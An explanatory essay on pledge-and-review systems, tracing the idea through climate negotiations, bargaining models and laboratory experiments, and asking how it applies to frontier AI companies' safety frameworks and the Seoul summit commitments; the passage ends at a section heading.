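# Pledge and review for frontier AI safety commitments

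## How pledge and review works, and which AI commitments it could cover

Pledge and review is a way for governments, companies or other parties to work towards a common goal without first agreeing what each of them must do. Each party sets its own commitment, reports on what it has done to meet it, and lets others review the result at set intervals. It then makes a new commitment, which the others expect to be better than the last. Governments have run much of their cooperation on climate change this way since 2009, and they use similar methods for human rights and arms control. Since 2023, several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have published safety promises that they wrote themselves. Those promises have only some of the parts of a pledge-and-review system.

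### The five parts

1. The pledge. A party states in public what it will do and by when. It picks the target itself.
2. The report. Some time later the party publishes what it has actually done.
3. The review. Someone other than the party checks the report. A reviewer can ask whether the party kept its pledge, and also whether the pledge was worth much in the first place.
4. The stocktake. Someone adds up all the pledges and judges whether they are enough, together, to reach the common goal. Every party can keep its word and the sum can still fall short.
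5. The revision. Each party makes a new pledge in the light of the review and the stocktake, and the cycle starts again.

The timing of a review affects what it can achieve. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) note in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* that an early draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included an "ex ante" review, after countries pledged but before they acted, and a "strategic" review afterwards. A review before anyone acts can still lead a party to strengthen a weak pledge, but it cannot show whether the party will keep it.

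The alternative to pledge and review is a negotiated common rule, where the parties bargain over a single text that fixes what each of them must do. *A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky 2011) gives the example of the treaty on oil pollution from ships, which prescribes in detail how tankers must be designed and built. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was also a common rule. Countries could choose how to cut their emissions, but the protocol fixed what kind of target they had, which gases it covered and how to count them, and countries negotiated the size of each national target.

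Bargaining can push a country to accept a stronger target than it would set for itself, but it can't make the country join the agreement. By Bodansky's account, the United States went to Kyoto prepared to hold its emissions steady but not to cut them, and accepted a 7% cut under pressure. If it had written its own pledge, it would presumably have promised only to hold them steady. But it never joined the protocol, and the countries that did accept Kyoto targets produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

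Both common rules and self-set pledges can be either binding or voluntary. The UN climate convention of 1992 legally obliged every country to draw up its own climate policies and report on them, but the treaty's negotiated target, a return to 1990 emission levels by 2000, was not binding. Common rules, like pledges, can also get stronger over time. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began as a common rule that halved the use of certain chemicals, and governments later amended it until it banned most of them.

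### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "pledge and review" came from Japan, or at least entered the climate talks through Japan. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991) lists an informal paper on a "pledge and review process" that the Japanese delegation submitted in Geneva on 20 June 1991. (The committee was the UN body that drafted the 1992 convention.) All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025), a blog post that draws on a book about the talks, dates the proposal to 23 June. According to the post, the White House was refusing any targets, most other industrialised countries wanted binding ones, and Japan was looking for something both could sign.

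Under the Japanese plan, each country would publish its pledge within three months of the convention's entry into force. The pledge would set out the country's past performance, its strategies, and "targets or estimates" for the resulting emissions. That wording would have allowed a country to pledge its own forecast. A team of experts from different countries would then send out questionnaires, visit, and write a public report on whether the country was carrying out its pledge and whether the pledge was appropriate. Publicity was the only pressure in the scheme. The paper in the committee's compilation expresses the hope that "international opinion will encourage positive action".

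Neither the pledge nor the review part of the paper provides for a stocktake or a second, better pledge. Japan supplied the name, but France had come closer to the full cycle three weeks earlier, in a submission dated 30 May. It proposed national strategies with progress reports, a scientific committee that could recommend stronger measures, a consolidated report to each conference of the parties, and a revision of every strategy after a number of years left blank in the draft.

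The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (1991) reported a split between delegations that wanted specific commitments and others that wanted countries to choose their own strategies. One delegation objected that pledge and review, unless tied to commitments, would not bring rich and poor countries any closer. Environmental campaigners called it "hedge and retreat". The 1992 convention kept a version of it by requiring countries to draw up and report on national policies. Governments turned to negotiated targets in 1995 and returned to national pledges at the Copenhagen conference in 2009.

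### Participation, ambition and compliance

People who disagree about whether such a system works are often measuring different things, such as participation, ambition or compliance. Participation is how many of the relevant parties have pledged and are reporting. Ambition is how much a pledge would achieve if kept. Compliance is whether a party does what it pledged. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, and improving one can worsen another.

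Suppose three countries share a polluted lake, and scientists say they must cut their combined yearly waste by 60 tonnes.

| | Round 1: pledged | Round 1: cut | Round 2: pledged | Round 2: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 5 | 30 | 18 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Country C | 5 | 5 | none | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 50 | 28 |

In the first round, all three countries take part and comply. Their pledges add up to a quarter of the 60 tonnes in cuts the lake needs, and perhaps they would have cut 5 tonnes each anyway. After a harsh review, C leaves, which lowers participation to two out of three. Ambition rises because A and B now pledge 50 tonnes between them. Compliance falls because both miss their pledges, together delivering 56% of what they promised. The lake still receives 13 tonnes less waste than it did after the first round, although someone who counted only kept promises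 would call the second round a failure.

The example presents the second round favorably because C does nothing. If C reacted by dumping 15 more tonnes, that would erase the gain.

### Free riding and the usual remedies

Free riding means gaining from others' efforts without making one's own. Barrett and Dannenberg built this problem into a laboratory game in which five players can contribute chips to a common pot to avert a loss of €20 each. The loss is certain if the group contributes half its chips or fewer, and becomes less likely with every chip above that. If all five contribute everything, each goes home with €24. A player who keeps every chip while the other four contribute all of theirs gets €30.50 on average, but if all five keep their chips, each gets only €14.50.

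In peer review, parties to the same system review each other, so governments judge governments or companies judge companies. Peers have influence over one another that outsiders may lack. They also have reason to be lenient, because the party they review will later review them.

In expert review, the reviewers are specialists who are independent of the parties. They can examine the facts with less to gain or lose, but they usually have nothing to bargain with. The Paris Agreement uses both kinds of review, with a technical review by experts and a discussion among governments. Japan's 1991 plan falls between the two because it leaves open whether its experts would speak for themselves or for the countries that sent them.

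Under a progression rule, each new pledge must, or is expected to, go further than the last. Sweden proposed something similar in 1991, sorting countries into perhaps five or six categories and moving them up to "more and more demanding commitments" as they became able to bear them. A progression rule can also give parties a reason to promise or do less now, because their current level becomes the minimum for the next pledge. This is known as the ratchet effect.

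A conditional pledge applies only if others make or keep a similar one. In 1991, for example, France told the negotiating committee that it would hold its carbon dioxide emissions below two tons per inhabitant a year by 2000, "provided that major industrialized countries take a similar approach". The condition protects a party against free riders, but if every party attaches one, they may all wait for each other.

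A unilateral pledge applies whatever others do. It is simpler to check because a reviewer needs to look at only one party, but it leaves that party at a disadvantage if its rivals do nothing.

### What a safety framework contains

Pledge and review could cover two kinds of AI commitment. The first is safety frameworks, the policies each company writes and publishes on how it will find and reduce severe risks from its models. The second is summit commitments, the promises that many companies or governments sign at the AI summits held since 2023.

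The central commitment in most safety frameworks is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will not proceed until certain protections are in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives an example. Suppose a model could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company would then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If the company couldn't do both, it would not release the model or even store it.

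A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the protections. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December of that year, and finds such thresholds in nine. Most of the thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Their wording varies a good deal. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. xAI's framework relies more on numerical scores.

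Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. The ideal test would give amateurs the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could make and release a biological weapon, but that would be too dangerous to run. The Carnegie primer describes substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or sets of biology questions. These are generally easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes isn't necessarily close to it. A failure can also be misleading if the testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities. Seven of the twelve frameworks address that problem, and nine specify when or how often to test.

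All twelve frameworks include safeguards against misuse of a released model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Eleven also include safeguards to secure the weights, since anyone who holds a copy may be able to undo the refusal training. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve provide for updating the framework and address accountability in some way, such as through oversight by a board or third parties. These counts show how many frameworks contain each kind of clause, but give little indication of how demanding the clauses are.

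### Which parts the AI commitments have

The main summit commitments for companies are the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, and METR counts four more that have joined since. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025.

| Part | Safety frameworks | Seoul commitments |
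|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Yes; each company writes its own | Yes; one shared text, under which each company writes its own framework |
| Report | In part; companies publish test results for particular models | In part; each signatory promised to publish a framework |
| Review | In part; frameworks mention internal or outside oversight | No regular review of all signatories |
| Stocktake | No; each covers one company's models | No |
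| Revision | Yes, but no general rule that a new version must be stricter | No fixed second round |

The two kinds fit together better than the table suggests. The Seoul text works roughly like a climate convention in that it commits everyone to make a pledge, and the frameworks are the pledges. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, similarly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them describe their own thresholds. As with the 1992 climate convention, the duty to have a policy is binding, but developers set much of the policy themselves.

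Scoring these pledges is harder than scoring a promise to cut emissions, because AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Whether one company's threshold is more ambitious than another's is therefore a matter of judgement. Compliance is also hard to assess, because the demanding part of an if-then promise applies only once a model gets near the threshold. Until then, a company can keep its word by running tests and doing little else. (If-then promises depend on what the company's own model can do, unlike the conditional pledges described above, which depend on what other parties do.) A reviewer who finds that a company has followed its framework so far would need to check whether the framework has yet required anything difficult.

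## The view that modest self-set pledges can be raised over time

Supporters of pledge and review mostly accept that first pledges will be weak. They think a reluctant party would not join at all if it had to pledge more, and that once it has joined, reports and reviews make it easier to ask it for more. Most of them developed this argument about climate change, where governments had already tried a stricter treaty.

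### Why start with weak pledges

The Paris terms made it awkward for a government to stay out. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) point out that under Kyoto, a government that accepted a target risked the embarrassment of missing it. Before Paris, each government could submit a plan in any format and at any level of ambition, so submitting nothing was the embarrassing choice. By December 2015, 187 countries had submitted plans. Governments could also fit their plans to what voters and industries at home would accept. Keohane and Oppenheimer expect this to make the plans easier to carry out than the Kyoto targets, which diplomats had negotiated with little input from domestic politics.

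Robert Falkner, who studies climate politics at the London School of Economics, adds that nobody can force a major power to make drastic emissions cuts. He thinks that combining national pledges with outside scrutiny and a progression rule might make cooperation more durable, but that it is far from clear the treaty can deliver this.

One reason later pledges might go deeper is that governments come to trust each other. An expensive emissions cut is a gamble if other countries may not follow, but a government that has seen others keep small promises has less reason to fear acting alone. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, think that many partial efforts could build this confidence and lead to larger cuts. World trade is an encouraging precedent. Governments began with a looser trade agreement and only later added the World Trade Organization's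 system for settling disputes. But climate pledges are harder to enforce, because countries can't exclude a polluter from the benefits of a stable climate the way they can deny market access to a country that breaks trade rules.

The other answer is learning. In Sabel and Victor (2016), *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, the main obstacle to a strict treaty is that governments don't know what deep cuts will cost or which policies will work. A cautious government would rather have deadlock than sign a promise it may be unable to afford. Sabel and Victor propose what they call experimentalist governance:

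1. The parties agree on a provisional goal, even if they agree on little else.
2. Governments, companies and local bodies try different ways of reaching it.
3. They report the results, and peers compare them.
4. The parties copy what worked, drop what failed and revise the goal.

On this view, the main purpose of review is to find out what works. Sabel and Victor wanted the United States, China and the European Union to volunteer their own policies for the first reviews, to show other countries that a serious review need not be threatening. Revision can loosen a pledge as well as tighten it, since experience may show that a goal was too strict.

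Sabel and Victor's best example is the Montreal Protocol. Technical committees worked out which substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were practical and what they cost, and governments adjusted the goals as they learned. Countries could also adjust their own commitments, within limits, where no substitute was available yet. However, the protocol set a common rule backed by trade penalties, and Sabel and Victor call penalties for failure essential. The example supports the claim that parties can strengthen their goals as they learn, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so when nothing happens to those who refuse.

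### Harstad's bargaining model

The economist Bård Harstad models part of this view mathematically in *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (2022). He assumes that the parties care only about themselves and works out when they would still pledge more than they would have done anyway. Each round of bargaining has three steps.

1. All parties announce their own contributions at the same time. No party can propose what another should do, or make its offer depend on another's.
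2. Each party sees the full list of pledges. By now the parties also know how much a delay would cost each of them.
3. Each party accepts or refuses the whole list. If all accept, the pledges take effect. If even one refuses, there is a delay and everyone pledges again.

Suppose first that everyone knows exactly how patient the others are. Whatever pledges the parties expect in the next round, one of them can offer slightly less now. The others will accept, because waiting would cost them more than the small shortfall. Every party can reason this way at any level of pledges, so no deal that benefits everyone is stable. (Harstad assumes here that parties don't punish each other for what happened in earlier rounds. If they do, almost any outcome is possible.)

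Uncertainty about patience changes this. How long a government will hold out depends on elections, the news and whatever else its leaders must deal with that month, and other governments can't foresee all of that when they write their pledges. A party that trims its offer therefore risks a refusal from someone patient enough to hold out, so it offers more to lower that risk.

If the deal is worth the same to every party, party i chooses the pledge that maximizes

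Uᵢ + the sum of wᵢⱼUⱼ over all other parties j,

where

wᵢⱼ = (ρᵢ / ρⱼ) × fⱼ(0) × E(θᵢ | θⱼ = 0).

- Uᵢ and Uⱼ are what the deal is worth to party i and to another party j, compared with no deal.
- wᵢⱼ is the weight that i in effect gives to j's payoff. At 0, i ignores j. At 1, i counts j's gains and losses as fully as its own.
- ρᵢ and ρⱼ are the two parties' average impatience, meaning the share of the deal's value that each loses per unit of delay.
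- θᵢ and θⱼ are chance factors that multiply each party's impatience in a given round. Their average is 1. If θⱼ is 0, party j happens to lose nothing by waiting.
- fⱼ(0) is the probability density of θⱼ at zero. It is high if j is quite likely to be almost perfectly patient.
- E(θᵢ | θⱼ = 0) is the value of θᵢ that i should expect when j is perfectly patient. It equals 1 if the two parties' patience is unrelated, and is lower if they tend to be patient at the same time.

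The weight wᵢⱼ comes from multiplying the probability that j refuses by i's loss from the resulting delay. Suppose i trims its pledge slightly, so that j loses a small amount. The probability that j refuses is fⱼ(0) times that amount, divided by j's average loss from a delay. Multiplying this probability by i's own loss from a delay gives wᵢⱼ times the amount j loses from the trim. The length of the delay cancels out because a longer delay makes a refusal less likely but more harmful to i. Party i therefore acts as though it cared about j's losses, but only because j might veto.

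Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, independently for each party, and the parties have the same average impatience. The density is then 1/2, and so is the weight. Harstad also uses a two-party case in which each unit one party pledges is worth 1 to the other, and a pledge of x reduces the pledging party's own payoff by x²/2. The best joint outcome is a pledge of 1 each, which leaves each party with a gain of 1/2. With a weight of 1/2, each pledges 1/2 and gains 3/8. Pledges of half the ideal size therefore bring three quarters of the possible benefit, because the first units pledged reduce a party's payoff the least.

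The formula gives the highest pledges that can last. Lower pledges can also last, unless small random errors in the process give each party a reason to pledge slightly more as a precaution.

A bigger limitation is that the result depends on the parties' power to refuse. Governments had that power over the Paris Agreement as a whole, since adopting it required consensus, but they don't vote on each other's later pledges. The model therefore fits the negotiation of the agreement better than the later rounds of pledges.

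### Shallow pledges and wider participation

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, puts this result into a larger model in which countries first decide whether to join. Joining has a cost, since a member must pledge more than it would choose to do alone. The benefit is that every other member raises its own pledge a little to take the new member into account. With equal countries, the number that join is

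n = ⌊1 + 2/w⌋,

where n is the number of members, w is the weight each gives to every other member's payoff, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Looser terms (a smaller w) attract more members because the cost of cuts rises with the square of the pledge, while the benefit rises only in proportion.

The table shows what follows for three weights. One unit is what each country would pledge in a two-country treaty with w = 1.

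| Weight w | Countries that join | Pledge per country | Total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/97 | 195 | 2 | 390 |

In Harstad's model, a country pledges as much in the loosest treaty as in the strictest, because it gives very little weight to each other member but there are 194 of them. Harstad notes that this exact balance depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. Harstad also chose the weight of 1/97, rather than measuring it, so that the model would produce 195 members, about the number of countries that pledged under Paris.

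The case for loose terms is weaker if many countries would join whatever the terms. Harstad compares weights of 1 and 1/97 and calculates that a committed core of countries does better under the loose treaty only if it has 28 or fewer members. Kyoto set targets for 37 countries. Seven of the countries on its original list later declined a second round of targets, which would have shrunk the core and made looser terms more attractive.

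Pledges can also rise in this larger model because countries that have promised cuts invest in renewable energy and, once they have built it, benefit from negotiating bolder promises. That is an argument for frequent rounds of negotiation, but frequent rounds also discourage investment, in a way that resembles the ratchet effect. Just before each new negotiation, a country in the model invests no more than it would have without any agreement, because it expects the next deal to share the benefits of its investment among all the members.

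### A laboratory test

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining game with 310 people at the University of Auckland. They played in pairs. Each player had 12 tokens and could put an even number of them into a shared project, which paid each player three quarters of a token for every token put in. Two players who kept everything ended with 12 tokens each, and two who contributed everything ended with 18. Everyone played 20 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner.

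In a control version, players contributed without pledging or voting. In the other three versions, they made pledges, saw their partner's pledge and voted on whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer carried out the pledges. If either refused, the project did not go ahead and each player received a fallback payment. The fallback was either 12 for everyone or a random draw of 6 or 18 for each player.

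| Version | Average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | none made | no vote | 2.6 |
| Review, fallback of 12 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Review, random fallback revealed before pledging | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Review, random fallback revealed after pledging | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

Players earned about 10% more under each of the three kinds of review than without review. This more than doubled their gain over the 12 tokens they would have had by keeping everything. Only the version with the fixed fallback clearly raised contributions, counting a refused deal as zero. In the other two versions, players who had drawn the high fallback could also gain by refusing a deal.

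These results are nearly the opposite of the theory's predictions. The theory predicted that self-interested players would pledge at most 2 tokens with the fixed fallback, and all 12 when they learned their fallback only after pledging. The fixed fallback produced the highest pledges, and contributions under it held up for all 20 rounds. Without review, contributions fell steadily.

Lippert and Tremewan explain that many people are willing to cooperate if their partner does. Review let them pledge a lot without risk, because they could still refuse the deal if their partner pledged little. Refusing also let them punish a partner while losing little themselves. If one player pledged everything and the other pledged half, a no vote by the first player lost that player 1.5 tokens and the partner 7.5. The late-revealed fallback seems to have weakened that threat. Players who drew 18 often accepted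 deals that left them worse off, apparently out of kindness to a partner who had drawn 6.

Harstad cites the experiment as broadly supporting the theory. The experiment supports the claim that a chance to refuse makes people offer more, but not that uncertainty is the reason.

Two other features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the result. The computer enforced accepted pledges, so no player could win a partner's agreement and then break the promise. Barrett and Dannenberg, whose players could break their pledges, found no gain in contributions. Partners also changed every round, so the experiment couldn't show whether two parties that keep meeting come to trust each other and promise more. With the fixed fallback, pledges held steady but did not clearly rise.

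### Reputation in place of a veto

Governments that can't veto each other's pledges can still criticize them. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that pledge and review will work only if outsiders can see what governments do, because otherwise a government has no reputation to lose. They expect most of the pressure to come from within each country, where campaigners and opposition politicians can point to an international promise and ask why the government isn't keeping it.

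In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested part of this in survey experiments with national samples of Americans. Foreign criticism increased public support for complying with the Paris Agreement. It had more effect when the country had partly kept its promises than when it had done nothing or kept them in full. Democrats responded more than Republicans. A government could reduce the effect by answering its critics. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

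Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor surveyed experts with experience of climate diplomacy for *Naming and Shaming as a Strategy for Enforcing the Paris Agreement* (2023). The experts expected shaming to work best in countries with good political institutions, a public that worries about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges.

Both studies suggest that criticism works best on parties that are already trying, and less well on the laggards that a pledge system most needs to influence. They also measure opinions rather than emissions, and a leader may give little weight to a small shift in public support. Melnick, who studies how international cooperation can conflict with political survival at home, concludes that pledge and review does not increase leaders' expected effort.

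### The AI version

Frontier AI companies face the same uncertainty that Sabel and Victor describe in climate policy. Nobody knows in advance which tests and safeguards will be practical. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then commitments as a way to find out. Companies can try different ways of testing models and protecting their weights, and regulators can later adopt what worked.

If-then commitments are also easy to agree to, because people can sign the same text without settling whether or when dangerous abilities will arrive. People who expect these abilities soon can support the commitments because they expect the safeguards to apply soon, while those who expect them late or never can do so because they expect to do little more than testing.

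A commitment can affect a company's plans well before any model reaches a threshold. If the company expects to reach the threshold in two years and can't release the model without strong security, it needs to hire security staff now. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. The primer also expresses hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build good safeguards because they need them to release their best models. The primer's author helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and encouraged companies to adopt them. The primer's evidence on this point is mostly what companies have said about their planning and hiring, which doesn't show that the commitments reduced risk.

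Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a post from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes how voluntary pledges might become law. First, a company writes its own policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at Seoul. Companies work out how to meet those goals, and the methods that work become normal practice. If some companies still don't follow these practices, or if the practices prove too weak, governments can make them compulsory and add further requirements. Aviation safety developed this way, through voluntary standards that later formed the basis of federal rules.

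Wildeford would wait to legislate because good rules are hard to write for a technology that lawmakers don't yet understand. The cautionary example is American environmental reviews, which can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

Voluntary practice may also matter in court before any new law passes. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most AI developers run a certain safety test, one that skips it becomes easier to sue, perhaps even if it never promised to run the test. Wildeford thinks that public promises put a company's reputation at stake as well, but only if governments and the public are paying attention. (The same post gives several reasons for pessimism.)

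The climate argument only partly applies to AI. Climate supporters expect countries to keep setting and raising their own pledges, whereas Wildeford expects governments to turn the best of the companies' pledges into common rules, and replacing pledge and review in this way would be part of its success.

In Harstad's model, the parties gain most from the strictest terms that still keep every relevant party in. That means a weight of about 1/97 for 195 equal countries, but for six equal AI companies it would be 2/5, nearly forty times as high. If only a handful of companies matter, the need for wide participation does less to justify shallow pledges.

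### What the view predicts

If the hopeful view is right, the records of pledge systems should show most of the following.

- Parties that joined on easy terms stay when others ask them for more.
- New pledges go further than old ones, and further than the parties would have gone anyway. A country whose emissions were already falling can raise its target without making any extra effort.
- Reviews lead to changes. Parties adopt methods that worked elsewhere, and those that receive specific criticism improve more than those that don't.
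- Parties keep most of their promises even as the promises become more demanding.
- AI companies' frameworks become more precise and stricter as their models approach the thresholds, good practices spread from one company to another, and governments write some of them into law.

High participation alone would be poor evidence that modest pledges can be raised over time, since easy terms should attract participants whether or not pledges ever rise. The strongest evidence against the view would be a system in which everyone stays, reports and keeps their pledges, but the pledges still require little more than business as usual. For AI, it would be companies loosening their frameworks just as their models approach a threshold.

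## The view that self-set pledges stay too weak

Critics of pledge and review expect parties to join, report and keep their promises while doing little more than they would have done anyway. Each party writes its own pledge, so it can promise something it already intends to do. For example, an AI company that already plans to run a certain test before every release can pledge to run it, do so, and truthfully report perfect compliance. A reviewer who checks only whether the company kept its pledge will find nothing wrong.

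Public criticism may not make pledges stronger, because if outsiders criticize broken promises more than small ones, a small promise is the safest kind to make. Governments also have reasons not to punish each other. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, a Harvard International Review article on the lessons of climate treaties for AI, points out that a government may not want to punish others for missing their Paris targets, because that could draw attention to its own failures.

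If the critics are right, a high compliance rate is poor evidence that a system works. A better test would compare what the parties did with what they would have done without the system, but nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. Economists have therefore made the comparison in laboratory games, where some groups play with pledges and reviews and others without them.

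### Bigger promises without much more action

Barrett and Dannenberg gave each of the five players in their game 20 chips. Five were black and worth €0.10 each to a player who kept them, and fifteen were red and worth €1 each. The black chips stand for cheap emissions cuts and the red ones for expensive ones. A group had only 25 black chips but needed more than 50 chips in the pot to have any chance of avoiding the €20 loss, so it had to put in red chips too.

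Above 50 chips, the arithmetic works like this:

1. Every chip in the pot pays each player €0.05, whoever put it there.
2. Each chip above 50 also lowers the probability of the loss by 2 percentage points. Two percent of €20 is €0.40 per player.
3. A red chip therefore returns €0.45 to its giver, in expectation, and €2.25 to the group of five.

After subtracting the chip's €1 cost, the group gains €1.25 but the giver loses €0.55. Below 50 chips, giving red ones loses money even for the group, because each chip returns only €0.25 in total. A player who wants to cooperate therefore needs to believe that the others will give enough to get past 50, and pledges could in principle create that belief.

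The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played three practice rounds and then one round for money. Each player proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then announced individual pledges. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Players contributed in two stages, and after the first stage they saw what the others had given.

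One version of the game had no review. In the other three, players graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, they graded after the pledges, between the two contributions, or after both.

Review raised pledges in all three versions and clearly raised targets in two of them, but it had much less effect on contributions. Contributions rose most when players knew that the grading would happen at the end. Those players gave 19% more than players without review, which lowered the average probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. If review made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine (p = .112).

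A fall of 22 percentage points would be valuable if it is real. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It shows that pledges can rise much more reliably than contributions, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

The six worst groups pledged 74.5 chips on average but gave 50 or fewer, which made the loss certain. In most of these groups, at least one player gave almost nothing in the first stage, and the others then cut back. Players graded each other most generously before anyone had contributed, with an average grade of 2.1 (lower is better), and those who pledged more got better grades. Grades given at the end averaged 3.6, and by then players with high pledges got worse grades because so many people had fallen short of theirs. Anyone who grades an AI company's safety framework on its wording alone similarly risks giving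 good grades to commitments that the company won't keep.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that pledge and review did harm, so they don't conclude that governments should drop it. They recommend adding other measures, such as trade arrangements and separate agreements on particular gases.

### Promises that were easy to keep

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, many players made ambitious promises and broke them. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, which is closer to what critics of the Paris Agreement describe.

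Their players worked in groups of three. Each chose an output q between 0 and 40 and earned 12 points per unit, unless a disaster wiped out that player's earnings for the round. The probability of a disaster was (Q/100)², where Q is the group's total output, up to a maximum of 1. Player i's expected earnings were therefore

12qᵢ × (1 − Q²/10,000).

A selfish player raises output until another unit would bring no gain, taking the others' output as fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives

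1 − Q²/10,000 − 2qᵢQ/10,000 = 0.

If all three players do this, Q = 3q, so 15q² = 10,000 and q is about 25.8. The risk of disaster is then 60%.

The best joint output maximizes the group's total expected earnings, 12Q × (1 − Q²/10,000). This gives 3Q² = 10,000, so Q is about 57.7, or 19.2 per player, and the risk is 33%. Each player expects about 154 points, compared with 124 when all three are selfish. But if two players keep their output at 19.2, the third can expect about 194 points by producing 33.5, which leaves the other two expecting about 111 each.

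The 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played three rounds without extra rules, then up to 15 more. In the versions with pledges, players promised a maximum output for three rounds at a time. The group accepted or rejected the list of pledges by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join. In some versions, members paid a fine of 8 points for every unit above their pledge. In others, players could move reputation points between the other two members of their group, and the player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

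| Version | Average output | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Output within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| No pledges, peer evaluation | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges, peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges, fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines, peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

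None of the additions reduced output. Participation was mostly high and compliance was excellent, but the average pledge was between 25.4 and 26.3 in every version, about what a selfish player would produce. It was also more than the players went on to produce, and most of them had pledged limits higher than the output they intended.

The fines improved compliance, but a player who expected to pay one could pledge a higher output or stay out. Peer evaluation didn't help either. Players took points from those who produced more, but those who lost points didn't cut their output afterwards. In the version with evaluation and no fines, players with looser pledges even received more points. Ambitious pledges were also rarer there than in the version with pledges alone, though that difference isn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

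One reason for caution is that players without pledges already produced less than predicted for selfish players, so pledges could reduce output by only about four more units before reaching the best joint result.

### When each contribution must match or beat the last

Under a progression rule like the one in the Paris Agreement, each new pledge is expected to go further than the last. This could remedy weak first pledges, but the ratchet effect could cancel the benefit, since companies may pledge less at first to keep later pledges easier to meet.

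*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) tested this with 340 participants in groups of four. Each game lasted five periods, and in each period a player could put up to 100 units into a common project. A selfish player would put in 15, while the group did best if everyone put in 90. In some groups, players could change their contributions freely. In others, they could never lower them, and in the rest they had to raise them every period.

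| Rule | First period | Last period | Average of all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 52 | 36 | 45 |
| Never lower | 23 | 39 | 32 |
| Always higher | 23 | 38 | 30 |

Contributions rose under both progression rules and fell without one, yet the groups without a rule contributed far more in total. Rising pledges are therefore weak evidence that a progression rule works, unless one also knows how much the rule lowered the parties' starting pledges.

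The ratchet rules lowered contributions by making cooperative people cautious. In theory, purely selfish players would contribute the same total under all three arrangements. But a player who starts generously under a ratchet rule can't cut back if the others turn out to be free riders. Players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game contributed less in the next under a ratchet rule, but hardly changed their contributions without one.

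Gallier and Sturm also cite an example from outside the laboratory, in Japan, where televisions sold in a target year had to be at least as energy efficient as the best product in an earlier base year. Manufacturers held back on efficiency so they could keep selling their less efficient models. An AI company might hold back in the same way if it expects regulators to make the strictest published framework the minimum for everyone.

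A newer experiment makes the ratchet look less harmful. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024), 368 people played a simpler game. The ratchet again cut first-round contributions by more than half, but later increases nearly made up for this. Contributions averaged 28.7 units out of 100 with the rule and 31.5 without it.

Splitting each round into five smaller decisions had a much larger effect, raising contributions to about 59 units with or without the ratchet. People could give a little, see what the others gave, and then give more. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that small steps build trust. However, the players saw real contributions, whereas a government or company that announces a new target every year may not have done anything yet.

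### One minimum for everyone

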